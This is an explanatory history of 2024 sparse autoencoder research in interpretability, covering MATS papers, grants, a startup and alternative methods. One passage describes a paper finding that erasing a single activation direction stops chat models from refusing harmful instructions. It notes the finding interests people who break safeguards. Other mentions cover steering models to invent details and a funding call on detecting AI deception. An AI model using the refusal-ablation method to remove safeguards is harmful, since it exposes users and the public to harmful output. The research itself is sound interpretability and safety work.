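Three of the summer papers proposed new SAE designs. OpenAI's TopK design had the drawback of using the same number of latents for every token. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* addressed this by applying the limit to a whole batch of tokens instead. With an average of 32 latents per token and a batch of four tokens, the SAE keeps the 128 largest activations in the batch, so it might use 10 for a simple token and 60 for a complicated one. On GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK and about as well as JumpReLU.

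Another scholar, Kola Ayonrinde, proposed a similar remedy called Mutual Choice, in which tokens and latents share one overall budget. A companion design, Feature Choice, instead limits the number of tokens on which each latent can be active. Two projects in the same cohort had independently, or nearly so, found almost the same fix for a design that OpenAI had published that June. Such overlap is a drawback of concentrating research on one method, although the agreement also gives some reassurance that the fix works.

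The third design, the Switch SAE, was meant to reduce the compute needed for training. It sends each activation vector to one of several smaller SAEs, so the number of latents can grow without every vector passing through all of them.

Three more papers addressed how to measure quality, a problem the laboratories had left unsolved. One used language models trained on chess and Othello games, where researchers know many of the properties a good SAE should find, such as whether a knight is on a given square. Another adapted a task in which a person removes misleading cues from a classifier by switching off the latents that seem irrelevant. The scholars had a language model choose the latents instead, so the test could be scored automatically.

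The last of the three treated an SAE as a way to compress activations, and preferred SAEs that gave the shortest accurate description of them. This measure penalises an SAE with a separate latent for everything, the failure that Gao and colleagues had warned about. On images of handwritten digits, SAEs with latents for sizeable line segments scored best, ahead of those with latents for whole memorised digits or tiny fragments.

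Four papers applied SAEs. In the first, the scholars found directions that track whether a model recognises a person or a film. By changing these directions, they could make the model refuse questions it could answer or invent details about things it did not know. The second paper traced how Gemma 1 2B works out a task from examples in its prompt, and the third used latents to choose steering vectors with fewer side effects. In the fourth, the scholars tried to remove dangerous biological knowledge from two small Gemma models. Editing single latents removed some of it with little other damage, but editing several at once to cover more topics had side effects at least as bad as those of an existing method that retrains the model.

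The remaining paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, challenged the hope that SAEs would reveal one correct list of a model's features. Several projects tested whether SAEs worked, so not all the scholars involved were promoting them.

### What other scholars worked on

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, the best-known interpretability paper in the summer list, did not use SAEs. The researchers studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found, in each, one direction in the residual stream that controlled whether the model refused a request. Erasing it stopped the model from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. MATS's page lists 389 citations for the paper, more than the 346 for all 11 SAE papers combined. Citations are a rough measure of value, and this paper also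 interested people who study how to break or strengthen a model's safeguards. Still, it shows that a MATS scholar could have a large influence in 2024 without working on SAEs.

The other five were more varied. One described how small networks carry out operations from group theory, a branch of algebra, and another found that a network trained on the puzzle game Sokoban represents its plan about 50 moves ahead. A third explained the geometric patterns in the activations of small transformers as they update their predictions. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* continued the work on interpretable architectures, using a type of layer simple enough that researchers can analyse its weights directly. The last was a long review of open problems in mechanistic interpretability. In the winter, three of the six had been about circuits or ways to test them, including one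 on a circuit in Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer.

The author lists show that scholars' subjects closely followed their mentors'. Of the 14 SAE and transcoder papers from the two cohorts, 11 have Nanda, Sharkey or Arthur Conmy, who like Nanda worked at Google DeepMind, as an author. Two of the other three are less directly connected to Nanda or Sharkey. Ayonrinde also worked with Sharkey, and two scholars from Nanda's stream co-wrote the board-game paper. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who mentored in the winter, is an author of five of the 12 other interpretability papers and none of the SAE ones. A handful of mentors could therefore make SAEs prominent in a cohort of 90, and Google DeepMind's decision to focus on SAEs influenced MATS through Nanda and Conmy.

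Some mentors were interested in more than SAEs, however. Nanda also supervised the refusal paper, and Sharkey is an author of the paper on bilinear layers. Michael Pearce, one of Sharkey's scholars, worked on both SAEs and interpretable architectures in the same programme, according to his MATS profile. Research on geometric patterns in transformers' predictions also spread through MATS. Paul Riechers worked on the first paper about them as a winter scholar. Adam Shai, its first author, was a mentor by the summer, when the cohort produced a follow-up to the paper.

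### After MATS, and other programmes

Scholars could continue their projects in a four-month extension, which 36 of the winter cohort joined. The deadlines for NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, and for a mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML, another such conference, fell in late May. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* notes that these dates shaped scholars' plans. About three-quarters of them published a paper, a blog post or code. Short deadlines favour projects with ready-made tools and a clear measure of success. Improving an SAE offered both, although much the same could be said of other interpretability work. Scholars praised TransformerLens, a general software library for studying transformers, and Nanda's training period for making the area easier to enter.

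Most scholars in the extension wanted to join a frontier laboratory, but when MATS contacted them about five months after the programme, it found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do this and succeeded. One had joined such a company, but not to work on safety. Of the 18 people who answered, a third were doing independent research and 22% were pursuing PhDs. This sample is small and has no separate figures for interpretability, but the results are consistent with a field that had far more applicants than jobs. Scholars may have chosen SAEs partly to get hired, but they did most of their work outside the large companies.

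Some of that work made SAEs easier for the next group to study. According to the MATS profile *Joseph Bloom*, Bloom was in Nanda's winter stream and wrote SAE Lens, a software package for working with SAEs. Bloom also mentored *A is for Absorption*, an SAE project at LASR Labs, a research programme in London. One member of the winter cohort co-founded Decode Research, which builds interpretability tools.

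According to MATS's profile *Can Rager*, Rager was a physics graduate who came to language model interpretability through ARENA, a course in engineering skills for AI safety research, and AI Safety Camp, a programme of part-time research projects. Rager had worked on circuits made of SAE latents before joining the summer cohort. Adam Karvonen joined the same stream, under Nanda, after independent research on a chess-playing language model, according to MATS's profile *Adam Karvonen*. During the summer, the two began work with Nanda and Decode Research on SAE Bench, a set of tests for comparing SAEs.

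## Grants, calls for proposals and startups

Donors paid for some of the earliest SAE work outside the laboratories, but according to public grant records, they mostly backed researchers who then chose to work on SAEs. A large funder named the method in a call for proposals in early 2025, but it was mainly looking for alternatives. The known grants for SAE work were small, and most of the money behind the turn to SAEs almost certainly came from the laboratories themselves.

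### Stipends before the method was popular

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) pools donations and makes grants, many of them to independent AI safety researchers. It supported Logan Smith and Hoagy Cunningham, who co-wrote the September 2023 paper on the Pythia models. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) report in *May 2023 to March 2024* that Smith had received $40,000 every six months for two years. The Smith grant they highlight was officially a stipend to build language model tools that would help alignment researchers with feedback and content, but the fund was paying for Smith's time, and Smith's team used SAEs.

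Linchuan Zhang, who wrote this part of the report, thought that the SAE work by independent researchers and Anthropic was among the most meaningful advances in AI safety and interpretability in 2023, but admitted to not being an expert. A senior figure in technical AI safety read a draft and strongly disagreed about the independent work. This person thought that Anthropic's paper, unlike the independent one, gave other researchers enough evidence to build on. If so, researchers would probably have turned to SAEs without the fund's money. The stipends did at least support people whom a laboratory wanted. Cunningham later worked with Anthropic, and Zhang believed that the company had hired some of the independent SAE researchers the fund supported.

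The fund raised its bar for mechanistic interpretability grants of all kinds, because it thought other funders and employers were now giving the field more attention and it wanted to encourage technical safety work on other agendas. Zhang and colleagues called the change mild to moderate.

The LTFF paid out about $5.4 million in those 11 months, in 141 grants on all subjects. One was $40,000 for Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid to turn their research on steering models into academic papers. Their method uses steering vectors and doesn't need an SAE.

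### Grants that named SAEs

Manifund, a non-profit funding platform, gives budgets to "regrantors", who can fund projects on their own judgement. Its public record shows that the first four grants by Neel Nanda, one of the regrantors, date from 2024. The first three all mentioned SAEs and came to $70,000. The fourth gave four MATS scholars $16,047 for computing to scale up a "promising new method" before the deadline for ICLR, a machine learning conference. Nanda has since given about $500,000 to other projects, of which only $6,800 went to one that mentions an SAE tool. Much of the rest went to work outside interpretability, including $200,000 to Forethought, a research organisation.

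The largest of the three SAE grants was $55,000 to Glen Taggart, a computer science graduate, for four to six months of independent research aimed at fixing anomalies in SAEs and making them more useful. The smallest went to Tom McGrath, a former DeepMind interpretability researcher. In *Train great open-source sparse autoencoders*, McGrath proposed to compare the available training methods, then train SAEs for GPT-2 small and, if funding allowed, for models of about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. McGrath was working unpaid and asked for $10,000 to cover computing. Nanda gave $4,000, and one other donor gave $25.

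Nanda gave his reasons on the project page. New ways to train SAEs were appearing with "wildly varying amounts of rigour", few people were replicating them, and he thought a careful comparison would help everyone in mechanistic interpretability. But he was less keen on a large investment in open SAEs, because his own team at Google DeepMind was also studying how to combine the new methods and hoped to release SAEs itself. The release of Gemma Scope that August showed he was right to worry about duplication. He also disclosed that McGrath's collaborator, Joseph Bloom, was one of his MATS scholars, and that both his scholars and his team stood to benefit.

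Nanda, the funder, was also a leading researcher in the field. He had encouraged McGrath to apply, supervised some of the likely users and led a team working on the same problem. His grants therefore reinforced a direction he was already promoting through his team and his MATS stream, and they do not represent a second, independent judgment that SAEs were promising.

Kunvar Thaman asked for $15,000 for *Exploring feature interactions in transformer LLMs through sparse autoencoders*, a project to study how latents in different parts of a model combine into circuits. Marcus Abramovitch, another regrantor, who knew less about the subject, gave $8,500. He expected good value for money, but his main reason was that he knew Thaman to be very smart and doubted that other donors would see it. He also hoped the project would help Thaman get into MATS or a similar programme.

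Longterm Wiki's third-party copy of the LTFF's records adds two entries for grants to Smith. One is titled *6 month salary for further pursuing sparse autoencoders for automatic feature finding*. The wiki matches it by recipient and amount to the other, a $40,000 stipend for "SAE-circuits" from the third quarter of 2024. The different titles suggest two grants of the same size, though they could be one grant recorded twice.

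| Recipient or project | Funder | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logan Smith, finding features with SAEs | LTFF | $40,000 | Not given |
| Logan Smith, SAE circuits | LTFF | $40,000 | Third quarter of 2024 |
| Kunvar Thaman, interactions between latents | Manifund | $8,500 | After September 2023 |
| Tom McGrath, open SAEs | Manifund | $4,025 | 2024 |
| Glen Taggart, improving SAEs | Manifund | $55,000 | 2024 |
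| *Understanding SAE features using Sparse Feature Circuits* | Manifund | $11,000 | 2024 |

These grants add up to about $159,000, or $119,000 if Smith's two grants are the same one. At Smith's rate of $80,000 a year, the larger amount would fund one researcher for about two years. By comparison, Anthropic's interpretability team alone had 17 people.

The total is too low, because some grants paid for SAE work without naming it. Longterm Wiki lists a $60,000 LTFF grant from July 2024 to Javier Ferrando Monsonís and Oscar Balcells Obeso, titled *4-months stipend to apply mechanistic interpretability to a real-world application, hallucinations*. They co-wrote the MATS paper on whether a model recognises a person or a film, which relied on SAEs. The table also leaves out money for shared tools. But even twice the total would be a small part of what the three large laboratories must have spent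 on salaries and computing.

Funders also supported mechanistic interpretability more generally. In April 2024, the LTFF gave Bryce Meyer $90,000 to maintain TransformerLens for a year, according to Longterm Wiki's *Year-long stipend to work as the primary maintainer of TransformerLens* (2026). Researchers use that library with or without SAEs. Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave $116,072 for mechanistic interpretability research at Northeastern, according to its *Northeastern University* (2023). It also gave a group led by Atticus Geiger $737,000 over two years for interpretability research, open course materials and a mentorship programme, according to its *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group*. That grant is more than four times the total in the table, and its stated purpose doesn't mention SAEs.

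### SAE Lens and Neuronpedia

Two grants from Manifund's regrantors in July 2023, before either of the autumn papers, may have helped SAE research more than any other grants. The regrantors gave $25,000 to Bloom, then an independent researcher, and $2,500 to Neuronpedia, a website built by Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer.

Neuronpedia was then a game in which players wrote explanations of what single neurons respond to. Austin Chen of Manifund paid the $2,500 from his own regranting budget after Lin had built a working version. In Manifund's *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen wrote that he admired the website and Lin's record of finishing apps, but had only a weak sense of whether the game would help AI safety. When another commenter asked why a language model couldn't write the explanations, Lin answered that the existing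 ones came from GPT-4 and weren't very good.

Bloom then trained SAEs on GPT-2 small, and Lin put the SAEs' roughly 295,000 latents on the site, each with its own page. By February 2024 Lin had dropped the game and was rebuilding Neuronpedia for researchers, mainly those working with SAEs. The earlier grants had run out by then, and Lin was paying the bills and working more than 70 hours a week. Lin asked for $250,000 to run the site for a year, including $3,000 to $5,000 a month for servers and databases. The LTFF later funded the project.

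SAE Lens is Bloom's software library for training SAEs and loading ones that others have trained. Neuronpedia is a website for examining the latents of trained SAEs. Each latent's page shows passages that activate it strongly, often with an explanation written by a language model, and visitors can type in a new sentence to see whether it activates the latent.

Without Neuronpedia and SAE Lens, a student who wanted to know whether GPT-2 small has a latent for legal language would have to record activations for millions of tokens, train an SAE on them and check that it had worked. The student would then have to run more text through the model, save the passages that most strongly activated each of thousands of latents, and build a way to browse them. With Neuronpedia, the student can search for latents with a matching description and test a few by typing in contracts and ordinary letters, which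 takes an afternoon and doesn't require a graphics processor. The student can then load the same SAE in SAE Lens for experiments that the website doesn't offer, such as measuring how the model's predictions change without the latent.

The tools saved the most work for people willing to use existing SAEs on a few popular models, and much less for anyone who wanted to try a different way of finding features. This gave newcomers another reason to choose SAEs, whatever they thought of the evidence.

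Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) lists the two grants among Manifund's greatest successes. According to Manifund, Bloom used the money to release SAE Lens and work with Google DeepMind on Gemma Scope, and now leads work on model transparency at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Neuronpedia later received money from several other funders, including OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants. Manifund was raising money when it published this account and had chosen its best results from three years of grants, so it probably gives itself generous credit. But the grants came before the excitement over SAEs, so the donors couldn't have been reacting to it.

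Neuronpedia remained free. In March 2025, Lin (2025), in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, released the site's code along with four terabytes of data.

### What funders asked for

OpenAI announced its Superalignment Fast Grants in December 2023 and listed interpretability as one of several subjects. More than a year later, Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million over five months for technical safety research. Its *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) contains the clearest statement of a funder's views on SAEs. It covers 21 areas, seven of them under model transparency. One of the seven is finding out which features a model represents, "with a focus on diversifying beyond sparse autoencoders, currently the most widely studied approach".

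The call came too late to have caused the concentration of 2024, but it shows that a major funder had noticed the concentration and wanted to spread the work out. Typical grants were to range from $50,000 to $5 million, so the smallest would be about the size of Taggart's, the largest SAE grant in the table.

Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a detailed guide for applicants, called SAEs and their descendants "a significant breakthrough for identifying representations" but also listed their problems. Features might have a more complicated geometry than SAEs assume. The part of the activations that SAEs fail to reconstruct seemed important and persistent. It was unclear how many latents had a single meaning, and some could be broken down further.

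Applicants in this area had to say which limitation of sparse dictionary learning they would address. Thoughtful changes to SAEs were eligible, but Open Philanthropy preferred larger departures from existing techniques. It discouraged "hill-climbing", which meant making small changes to raise a score on an established measure. These preferences would have put many proposals for new SAE designs at a disadvantage.

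The guide suggested several alternatives. Researchers could look for features that aren't sparse, such as position in the text, which a model represents for every token. They could also look for features that don't correspond to directions, or merge very narrow latents into broader ones. A more radical proposal was to split up the model's weights instead of its activations.

Open Philanthropy set a high bar for proposals to design more transparent architectures, even though this approach was neglected. It was most interested in practical applications of model internals, and required applicants in that area to compare their methods with the best methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs. As a warning, it cited a study in which steering a model with SAE latents reduced bias no better than careful prompting. Open Philanthropy also said that its list reflected what its grant evaluators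 knew about and was not a ranking of the most important research.

Two later calls covered interpretability in general and set problems for researchers to solve. Schmidt Sciences (2026), in *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability*, offered between $300,000 and $1 million per project for new ways to detect and mitigate deceptive behaviour in AI models. Martian, a company that works on interpretability, offered grants and prizes and was particularly interested in better benchmarks. It complained that researchers often compared a new method only with other interpretability methods, or judged it on hand-picked examples.

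### Goodfire

Goodfire, the best-known startup in this area, came out of the same small group of people. McGrath co-founded the company, which sells interpretability tools, in 2024. That August it announced a $7 million seed round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners. The round exceeded the LTFF's total payouts, on all subjects, in the 11 months to March 2024. Anthropic had published its SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet three months before the announcement, so these investors were also backing a method that a laboratory had already made prominent.

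Goodfire's first product, Ember, gave developers access to open Llama models with SAEs attached. A developer could search for a latent by its description, turn it up or down, and see how the model's answers changed. Ember tested whether people would pay to steer a model through its latents when they could write a better prompt for almost nothing.

Investors, including Anthropic, put another $50 million into Goodfire in April 2025, and the company raised $150 million more in February 2026. Both sums funded the whole company, whose research had broadened by then. Goodfire still used SAEs, but Lee Sharkey, who co-wrote the September 2023 paper, had joined and was working on splitting up a model's weights, the alternative that Open Philanthropy had suggested.

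## What happened to other approaches in 2024

Most of the alternatives that Open Philanthropy hoped to fund in early 2025 were already under way while SAEs were becoming popular, and few shrank in 2024. Some older ways of splitting up activations became less popular, and one prominent team stopped analyzing circuits neuron by neuron. Work on probes, steering vectors, causal abstraction and training continued, but apparently grew much less than SAE work. Circuit analysis partly merged with SAE work, because some researchers began to build circuits out of SAE latents. Nobody seems to have published a count of researchers by method, so the evidence comes from author lists, research plans and reviews of the field.

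The clearest decline was in older methods that need no labels, such as principal component analysis. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review with 29 authors, called dictionary learning the most popular family of such methods and noted that the older ones no longer predominated. One technical reason was that a vector of 512 numbers has at most 512 principal components, so principal component analysis can't separate thousands of overlapping features. Researchers who believed in superposition therefore had reason to drop it, regardless of what others were doing.

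### Circuit analysis by activation patching

Activation patching finds the parts of a model that cause a difference between two outputs. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, explains it with two prompts. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the Eiffel Tower prompt and saves the activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt but replaces the activation at one layer and token with the saved one. If the model now answers "Paris", that activation was enough to change the answer. If it still answers "Rome", the relevant information was somewhere else. A full experiment repeats this over many layers, tokens and pairs of prompts.

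Patching between these two prompts can't reveal how the model determines that the answer should be a city, because both prompts call for one. The results also depend on the direction of the patch. Suppose that either of two attention heads is enough to produce an answer. Disabling one head at a time will change nothing, so a researcher will miss both, but starting from a run without the answer and restoring one head at a time will reveal both. If the answer requires both heads, only disabling them one at a time will reveal them. The backup heads in GPT-2 small caused this kind of problem.

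Activation patching remained in active use in 2024. It tests whether a component affects a model's output, whereas an SAE suggests what the model represents. Patching also needs no training, only one run of the model for each patch. In April 2024, Heimersheim and Nanda called the method popular and collected advice on its pitfalls in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a review from the same month, gave it a section among the main methods of intervention. In January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues still described the search for circuits as a prominent line of research, although they thought its standard procedure had serious flaws. Researchers had mostly chosen simple tasks, and a circuit that matched the model's average performance on a task could match it poorly on individual prompts.

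One team, at Google DeepMind, did move away from this work. *Fact Finding*, by Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, reported around the end of 2023 on the team's attempt to explain how Pythia 2.8B recalls facts. They gave the model the names of 1,500 athletes and studied how its early MLP layers look up whether each one plays baseball, basketball or American football. They could read the sport from the activations with a linear projection, but they couldn't explain how the neurons computed it, and they felt they had fallen short of their main goal. They recommended studying how models represent facts, with probes and SAEs, and treating the early layers as a look-up table that may have no further structure.

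Three of the four researchers, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and János Kramár, co-wrote the team's April 2024 SAE update with four others, according to *GDM Mech Interp Progress Updates*. This is the best-documented move from circuits to SAEs. The team had tried a hard circuit problem and failed, concluded that superposition was in the way, and turned to a method designed for superposition. The move looks more like a response to evidence than to fashion, though the team could also have chosen probes, which it had recommended in the same sentence.

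### Circuits made of latents

Other circuit researchers brought SAEs into their work. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (March 2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues objected that earlier circuits consisted of heads and neurons that were too polysemantic to interpret. Probes and similar methods could find more specific units, but only if the researcher already knew what to look for. Marks and colleagues therefore trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream at every layer of Pythia-70M and built their circuits from the latents.

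Take the prompts "The teacher" and "The teachers", which call for "is" and "are". To measure the model's preference, Marks and colleagues used

m = log P("are") − log P("is")

Exact patching would require a separate run for each of a very large number of latents. They avoided this by estimating each latent's effect from a gradient, which measures how fast m changes as the latent changes:

effect ≈ gradient of m × (latent's value on "The teachers" − its value on "The teacher")

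Suppose that a latent for singular nouns has the value 2 on "The teacher" and 0 on "The teachers", and that its gradient is −0.3. The estimated effect of switching this latent off is −0.3 × (0 − 2) = 0.6, which would raise the odds of "are" over "is" by about 80%. Two forward passes and one backward pass through the model give this estimate for every latent at once. The estimates were too low in the earliest layers, so for their main experiments Marks and colleagues used a slower version that takes the gradient at ten points between the two values. To build a circuit, they then kept the latents with large effects and estimated the connections between them in a similar way.

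The SAEs left 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations unreconstructed. Marks and colleagues added the missing part back as "error nodes", so that the latents and errors together reproduced the model exactly.

On four tests of subject-verb agreement, a circuit of SAE latents and error nodes needed fewer than 100 nodes to account for most of the model's performance, whereas a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. Marks and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison favours the latents, because a single error node contains everything that one SAE missed at one token. Without the error nodes for the residual stream, the circuits performed much worse. Anthropic pointed out in its April 2024 update that an SAE with no latents would produce a small circuit made only of error nodes, which would explain nothing.

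Marks and colleagues also examined one circuit by hand, for prompts such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb must agree with "athlete". Some latents detected whether the subject was singular or plural. Others detected the end of the clause about the managers, and the model carried the subject's number forward to that point. This is a readable account of a grammatical rule, but they had cut the circuit to 86 nodes to make it manageable, and it accounted for only 21% of the model's performance.

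Their practical test used a classifier meant to identify people's professions from text. In its training data, gender predicted profession perfectly. On balanced data, the classifier was right about profession 61.9% of the time, while its answers matched gender 87.4% of the time. A person then looked through the latents that influenced it and switched off those that seemed to be about gender. Accuracy on profession rose to 88.5%, and the match with gender fell to 54.0%, close to chance. Retraining then raised accuracy to 93.1%, about the same as a classifier trained on balanced data. Switching off neurons instead gave only 75.5%, even with labels to help choose them. MATS scholars later automated this task to score SAEs.

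The six authors included David Bau and Yonatan Belinkov, who had both studied the internals of neural networks before SAEs became popular. Bau, Marks and Can Rager later co-wrote *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024), the board-game paper from the summer MATS cohort. Someone counting SAE papers would see that these three had taken up SAEs, but not that they still worked on circuits. Circuit analysis had also only partly adopted SAEs. Sharkey and colleagues noted that most circuit work still used whole heads and MLP layers as its components and that latents were a more recent choice. Circuit researchers later found ways to work without SAEs. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), for example, traces circuits using ordinary MLP neurons.

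### Causal abstraction and distributed alignment search

Causal abstraction starts from a guess about the algorithm a model uses. The researcher writes the guess down as a small program and checks whether changing a variable in the program has the same effect as changing some part of the model.

Suppose a model can answer both "(4 + 1) × 3 =" and "(2 + 5) × 6 =". It might first work out the sum in brackets and store it somewhere. To test a possible location, the researcher runs the model on the first problem but replaces the activation there with the one from the second. If that activation holds the sum, and nothing else that differs between the problems, the model should now calculate 7 × 3 and answer 21, which is not the answer to either problem. One success is weak evidence, but success over hundreds of pairs is much stronger.

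Because of superposition, the sum may lie along a direction that no single neuron corresponds to. Distributed alignment search (DAS), developed by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, learns the direction. If b is the activation on the first problem, s the activation on the second, and r a direction of length 1, DAS replaces b with

b′ = b + (r·s − r·b) r

If b = (3, 1), s = (1, 5) and r = (0.6, 0.8), the component along r is 2.6 for b and 4.6 for s. The new activation is (4.2, 2.6), which has the same component along r as s and is otherwise unchanged from b. Training keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts r until the altered model gives the answers the program predicts, such as 21. In practice, DAS often learns several directions together.

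Unlike SAE training, DAS training tests whether the representations it finds affect the model's behaviour. But the researcher has to supply a hypothesis and many closely matched pairs of examples, which is easy for arithmetic and hard for something like deception. DAS is therefore poorly suited to finding things nobody expected, which is the main appeal of SAEs.

DAS can also pass its test too easily. When activation vectors are large enough, a flexible search may find a direction that passes even in a network with random weights. Researchers guard against this by checking whether the direction still works on new kinds of examples. Sharkey and colleagues describe an unresolved dispute over whether DAS can find illusory mechanisms. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that it can, and Wu and colleagues disagreed in 2024.

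There is little sign that people left this work. Geiger and colleagues continued to publish on it, and Open Philanthropy funded Geiger's group. It may have lost some attention to SAEs. Makelov and colleagues published an evaluation of SAEs in 2024, and there are anecdotes of junior researchers who thought SAEs were the only conceivable way to do interpretability. These anecdotes can't show how common that belief was, but a researcher who held it would not have considered DAS.

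### Probes and steering vectors

To build a probe for harmful requests, a researcher might label 1,000 requests as harmful or harmless, record the model's activation x for each, and fit weights w and a constant b so that w·x + b is positive for the harmful ones. The probe can then score any new request.

A researcher can build a steering vector by running the model on an angry phrase and a calm one, then subtracting the calm phrase's activations from the angry phrase's. Adding the difference to the activations while the model writes about something else should make the text angrier. This method doesn't need an SAE, and the vector can be ready within minutes on a small model.

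With either method, the researcher chooses the concept, whereas an SAE may have no latent for it. Sharkey and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Kissane and colleagues that SAEs trained on ordinary text generally lacked a good latent for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat data had one. The drawback of both methods, as with DAS, is that the researcher has to know what to look for.

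Steering became more popular in 2024. Several of the steering papers that Sharkey and colleagues cite are from that year, and the summer MATS cohort's paper on refusal relied on a related method. Google DeepMind also applied SAEs to steering in April 2024, using them to break down existing steering vectors for GPT-2 XL into latents. A single latent for anger improved on the original anger vector, but the results for a wedding vector were mixed, and the SAE's reconstruction of that vector steered slightly worse than the original. At the time, SAEs could reasonably be seen as a possible way to improve steering rather than replace it.

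Probing was an established method with a large literature outside mechanistic interpretability, so author lists from the SAE laboratories are a poor guide to how many people worked on it. It may have lost some standing as a research topic because a new probe is seldom publishable on its own. Probes outperformed SAEs in several tests in 2025, and researchers might have made those comparisons earlier if they had given probes more attention in 2024.

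### How structure forms during training

Most interpretability researchers study finished models, but a smaller group looks at when and why a model's parts form during training. A well-known example concerns induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. If "Mrs Dursley" has appeared in a text, an induction head helps the model predict "Dursley" after the next "Mrs". Olsson and colleagues found in 2022 that these heads appear at about the same point in training as the model's ability to learn from its context (cited in Sharkey et al.).

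In 2024 much of the theory for this work came from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that relates how a model generalises to the shape of its loss near the best parameters. Its central quantity is the learning coefficient. For example, two models with one parameter w each might have losses w² and w⁴. Both losses are lowest at w = 0, but the range of w with a loss below 0.0001 is 0.02 wide for the first model and 0.2 wide for the second. For any small threshold ε, the widths are proportional to ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/4), and the exponents 1/2 and 1/4 are the learning coefficients. The second model's lower coefficient means that more settings of its parameter do nearly as well as the best one, and in this sense it is simpler.

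Real models have far too many parameters for researchers to measure this range directly, so they estimate the coefficient from random samples near the trained weights. They repeat the estimate at many points in training and look for sharp changes, which may mark the formation of new structure. An SAE trained on a finished model can't show this history. Training one at every checkpoint could show latents appearing, but the compute needed would grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints.

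Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, a research organisation, and Daniel Murfet of the University of Melbourne worked on this approach in 2024, and both co-wrote Sharkey and colleagues' review. The review cites two papers from that year on how models develop in stages. The approach was small but active, and there is no record of a team leaving it for SAEs. Its mathematics may have limited it more than competition did, since, according to the review, theories of this kind had not yet produced objects that were easy to use for interpretability.

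### Interpretable architectures

Researchers can also change the design of a model to make it easier to analyse. In one proposal, bilinear layers replace the MLP's ReLU with multiplication. A bilinear unit takes two linear readings of its input and multiplies them, for example:

(x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) = x₁² − x₂²

Anyone who knows the weights can see that this unit compares the sizes of the two inputs for every possible input. A layer of ReLU neurons has no such simple formula, because its behavior depends on which neurons are above zero. The formula for a bilinear layer covers all cases, whereas an SAE has to be trained on examples and may miss whatever those examples lack.

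In April 2024, Anthropic was still setting up its architectures group, an experimental group with members on both the interpretability team and the team that trains its models. It was to be smaller than the main interpretability teams, but its creation shows that architecture research was growing even at the lab most associated with SAEs.

One of the group's concerns was layer normalisation, a step in transformers that rescales each activation vector to a standard size. This makes each component's effect depend on all the others. If one component's output doubles, the rescaling shrinks the contributions of the rest. Anthropic had spent years trying to remove it. Stefan Heimersheim, co-author of the patching guide, also published work in 2024 on removing it. Michael Pearce and colleagues continued the research on bilinear layers.

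This approach also had problems of its own. Sharkey and colleagues reported that many attempts to make activations interpretable had produced less capable models, and that superposition had still returned. A company that has already trained an expensive model can apply an SAE to it, but would have to train a new model to benefit from a new architecture. Research on the approach continued after 2024, for example in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025).

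### Splitting up the weights

SAEs and the methods above mostly study activations. Decomposing a model's weights instead means looking for pieces that add up to the original weights, with only a few pieces in use on any one input. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by this matrix:

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Output 2 | 1 | 2 |

The matrix is the sum of two simpler matrices, the first with 1.5 in all four places and the second with 0.5 on the diagonal and −0.5 elsewhere. On the input (1, 1), the first gives the whole output, (3, 3), and the second gives zero. On the input (1, −1), the first gives zero and the second gives the whole output, (1, −1). The layer therefore has two separate mechanisms, one that triples whatever the inputs have in common and one that passes on the difference between them. An SAE trained on the layer's inputs might find the directions (1,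 1) and (1, −1), but the researcher would need further experiments to learn what the layer does with them.

The example is easy because the matrix is tiny and the right pieces are known. In a real model, many sets of pieces add up to the same weights, and it is hard to find the set in which each piece does one job.

There was very little work on weight decomposition in 2024, so SAEs can hardly have crowded it out. Sharkey and colleagues wrote that the field focused on activations and paid little attention to how weights compute them. If SAEs harmed this approach, they did so by delaying its start. But some of the dissatisfaction that led to weight decomposition came from people who had worked on SAEs, including Lee Sharkey. They might not have seen the need for it without that experience.

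### Which alternatives researchers thought worth trying

In mid-2024 the interpretability team at Apollo Research published a list of 46 projects, counting each top-level idea once, that it had considered working on next. The team hoped newcomers would use this list instead of an older one by Nanda, which it thought no longer reflected the frontier of mechanistic interpretability.

| Apollo's category | Project ideas |
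|---|---|
| Foundations of dictionary learning | 23 |
| Applied interpretability | 9 |
| Theory | 6 |
| Interpretable architectures | 3 |
| Meta-research and philosophy | 3 |
| Finding features without dictionary learning | 1 |
| Engineering | 1 |

Half of the 46 project ideas were about improving or understanding dictionary learning. At least six in other categories also relied on it, such as applying SAEs to a speech recognition model or to a small transformer with bilinear layers, bringing the total to at least 29 (63%). None of the ideas was mainly about activation patching, DAS, probes or steering vectors. A newcomer who relied on this list would have had a distorted picture of the methods in use.

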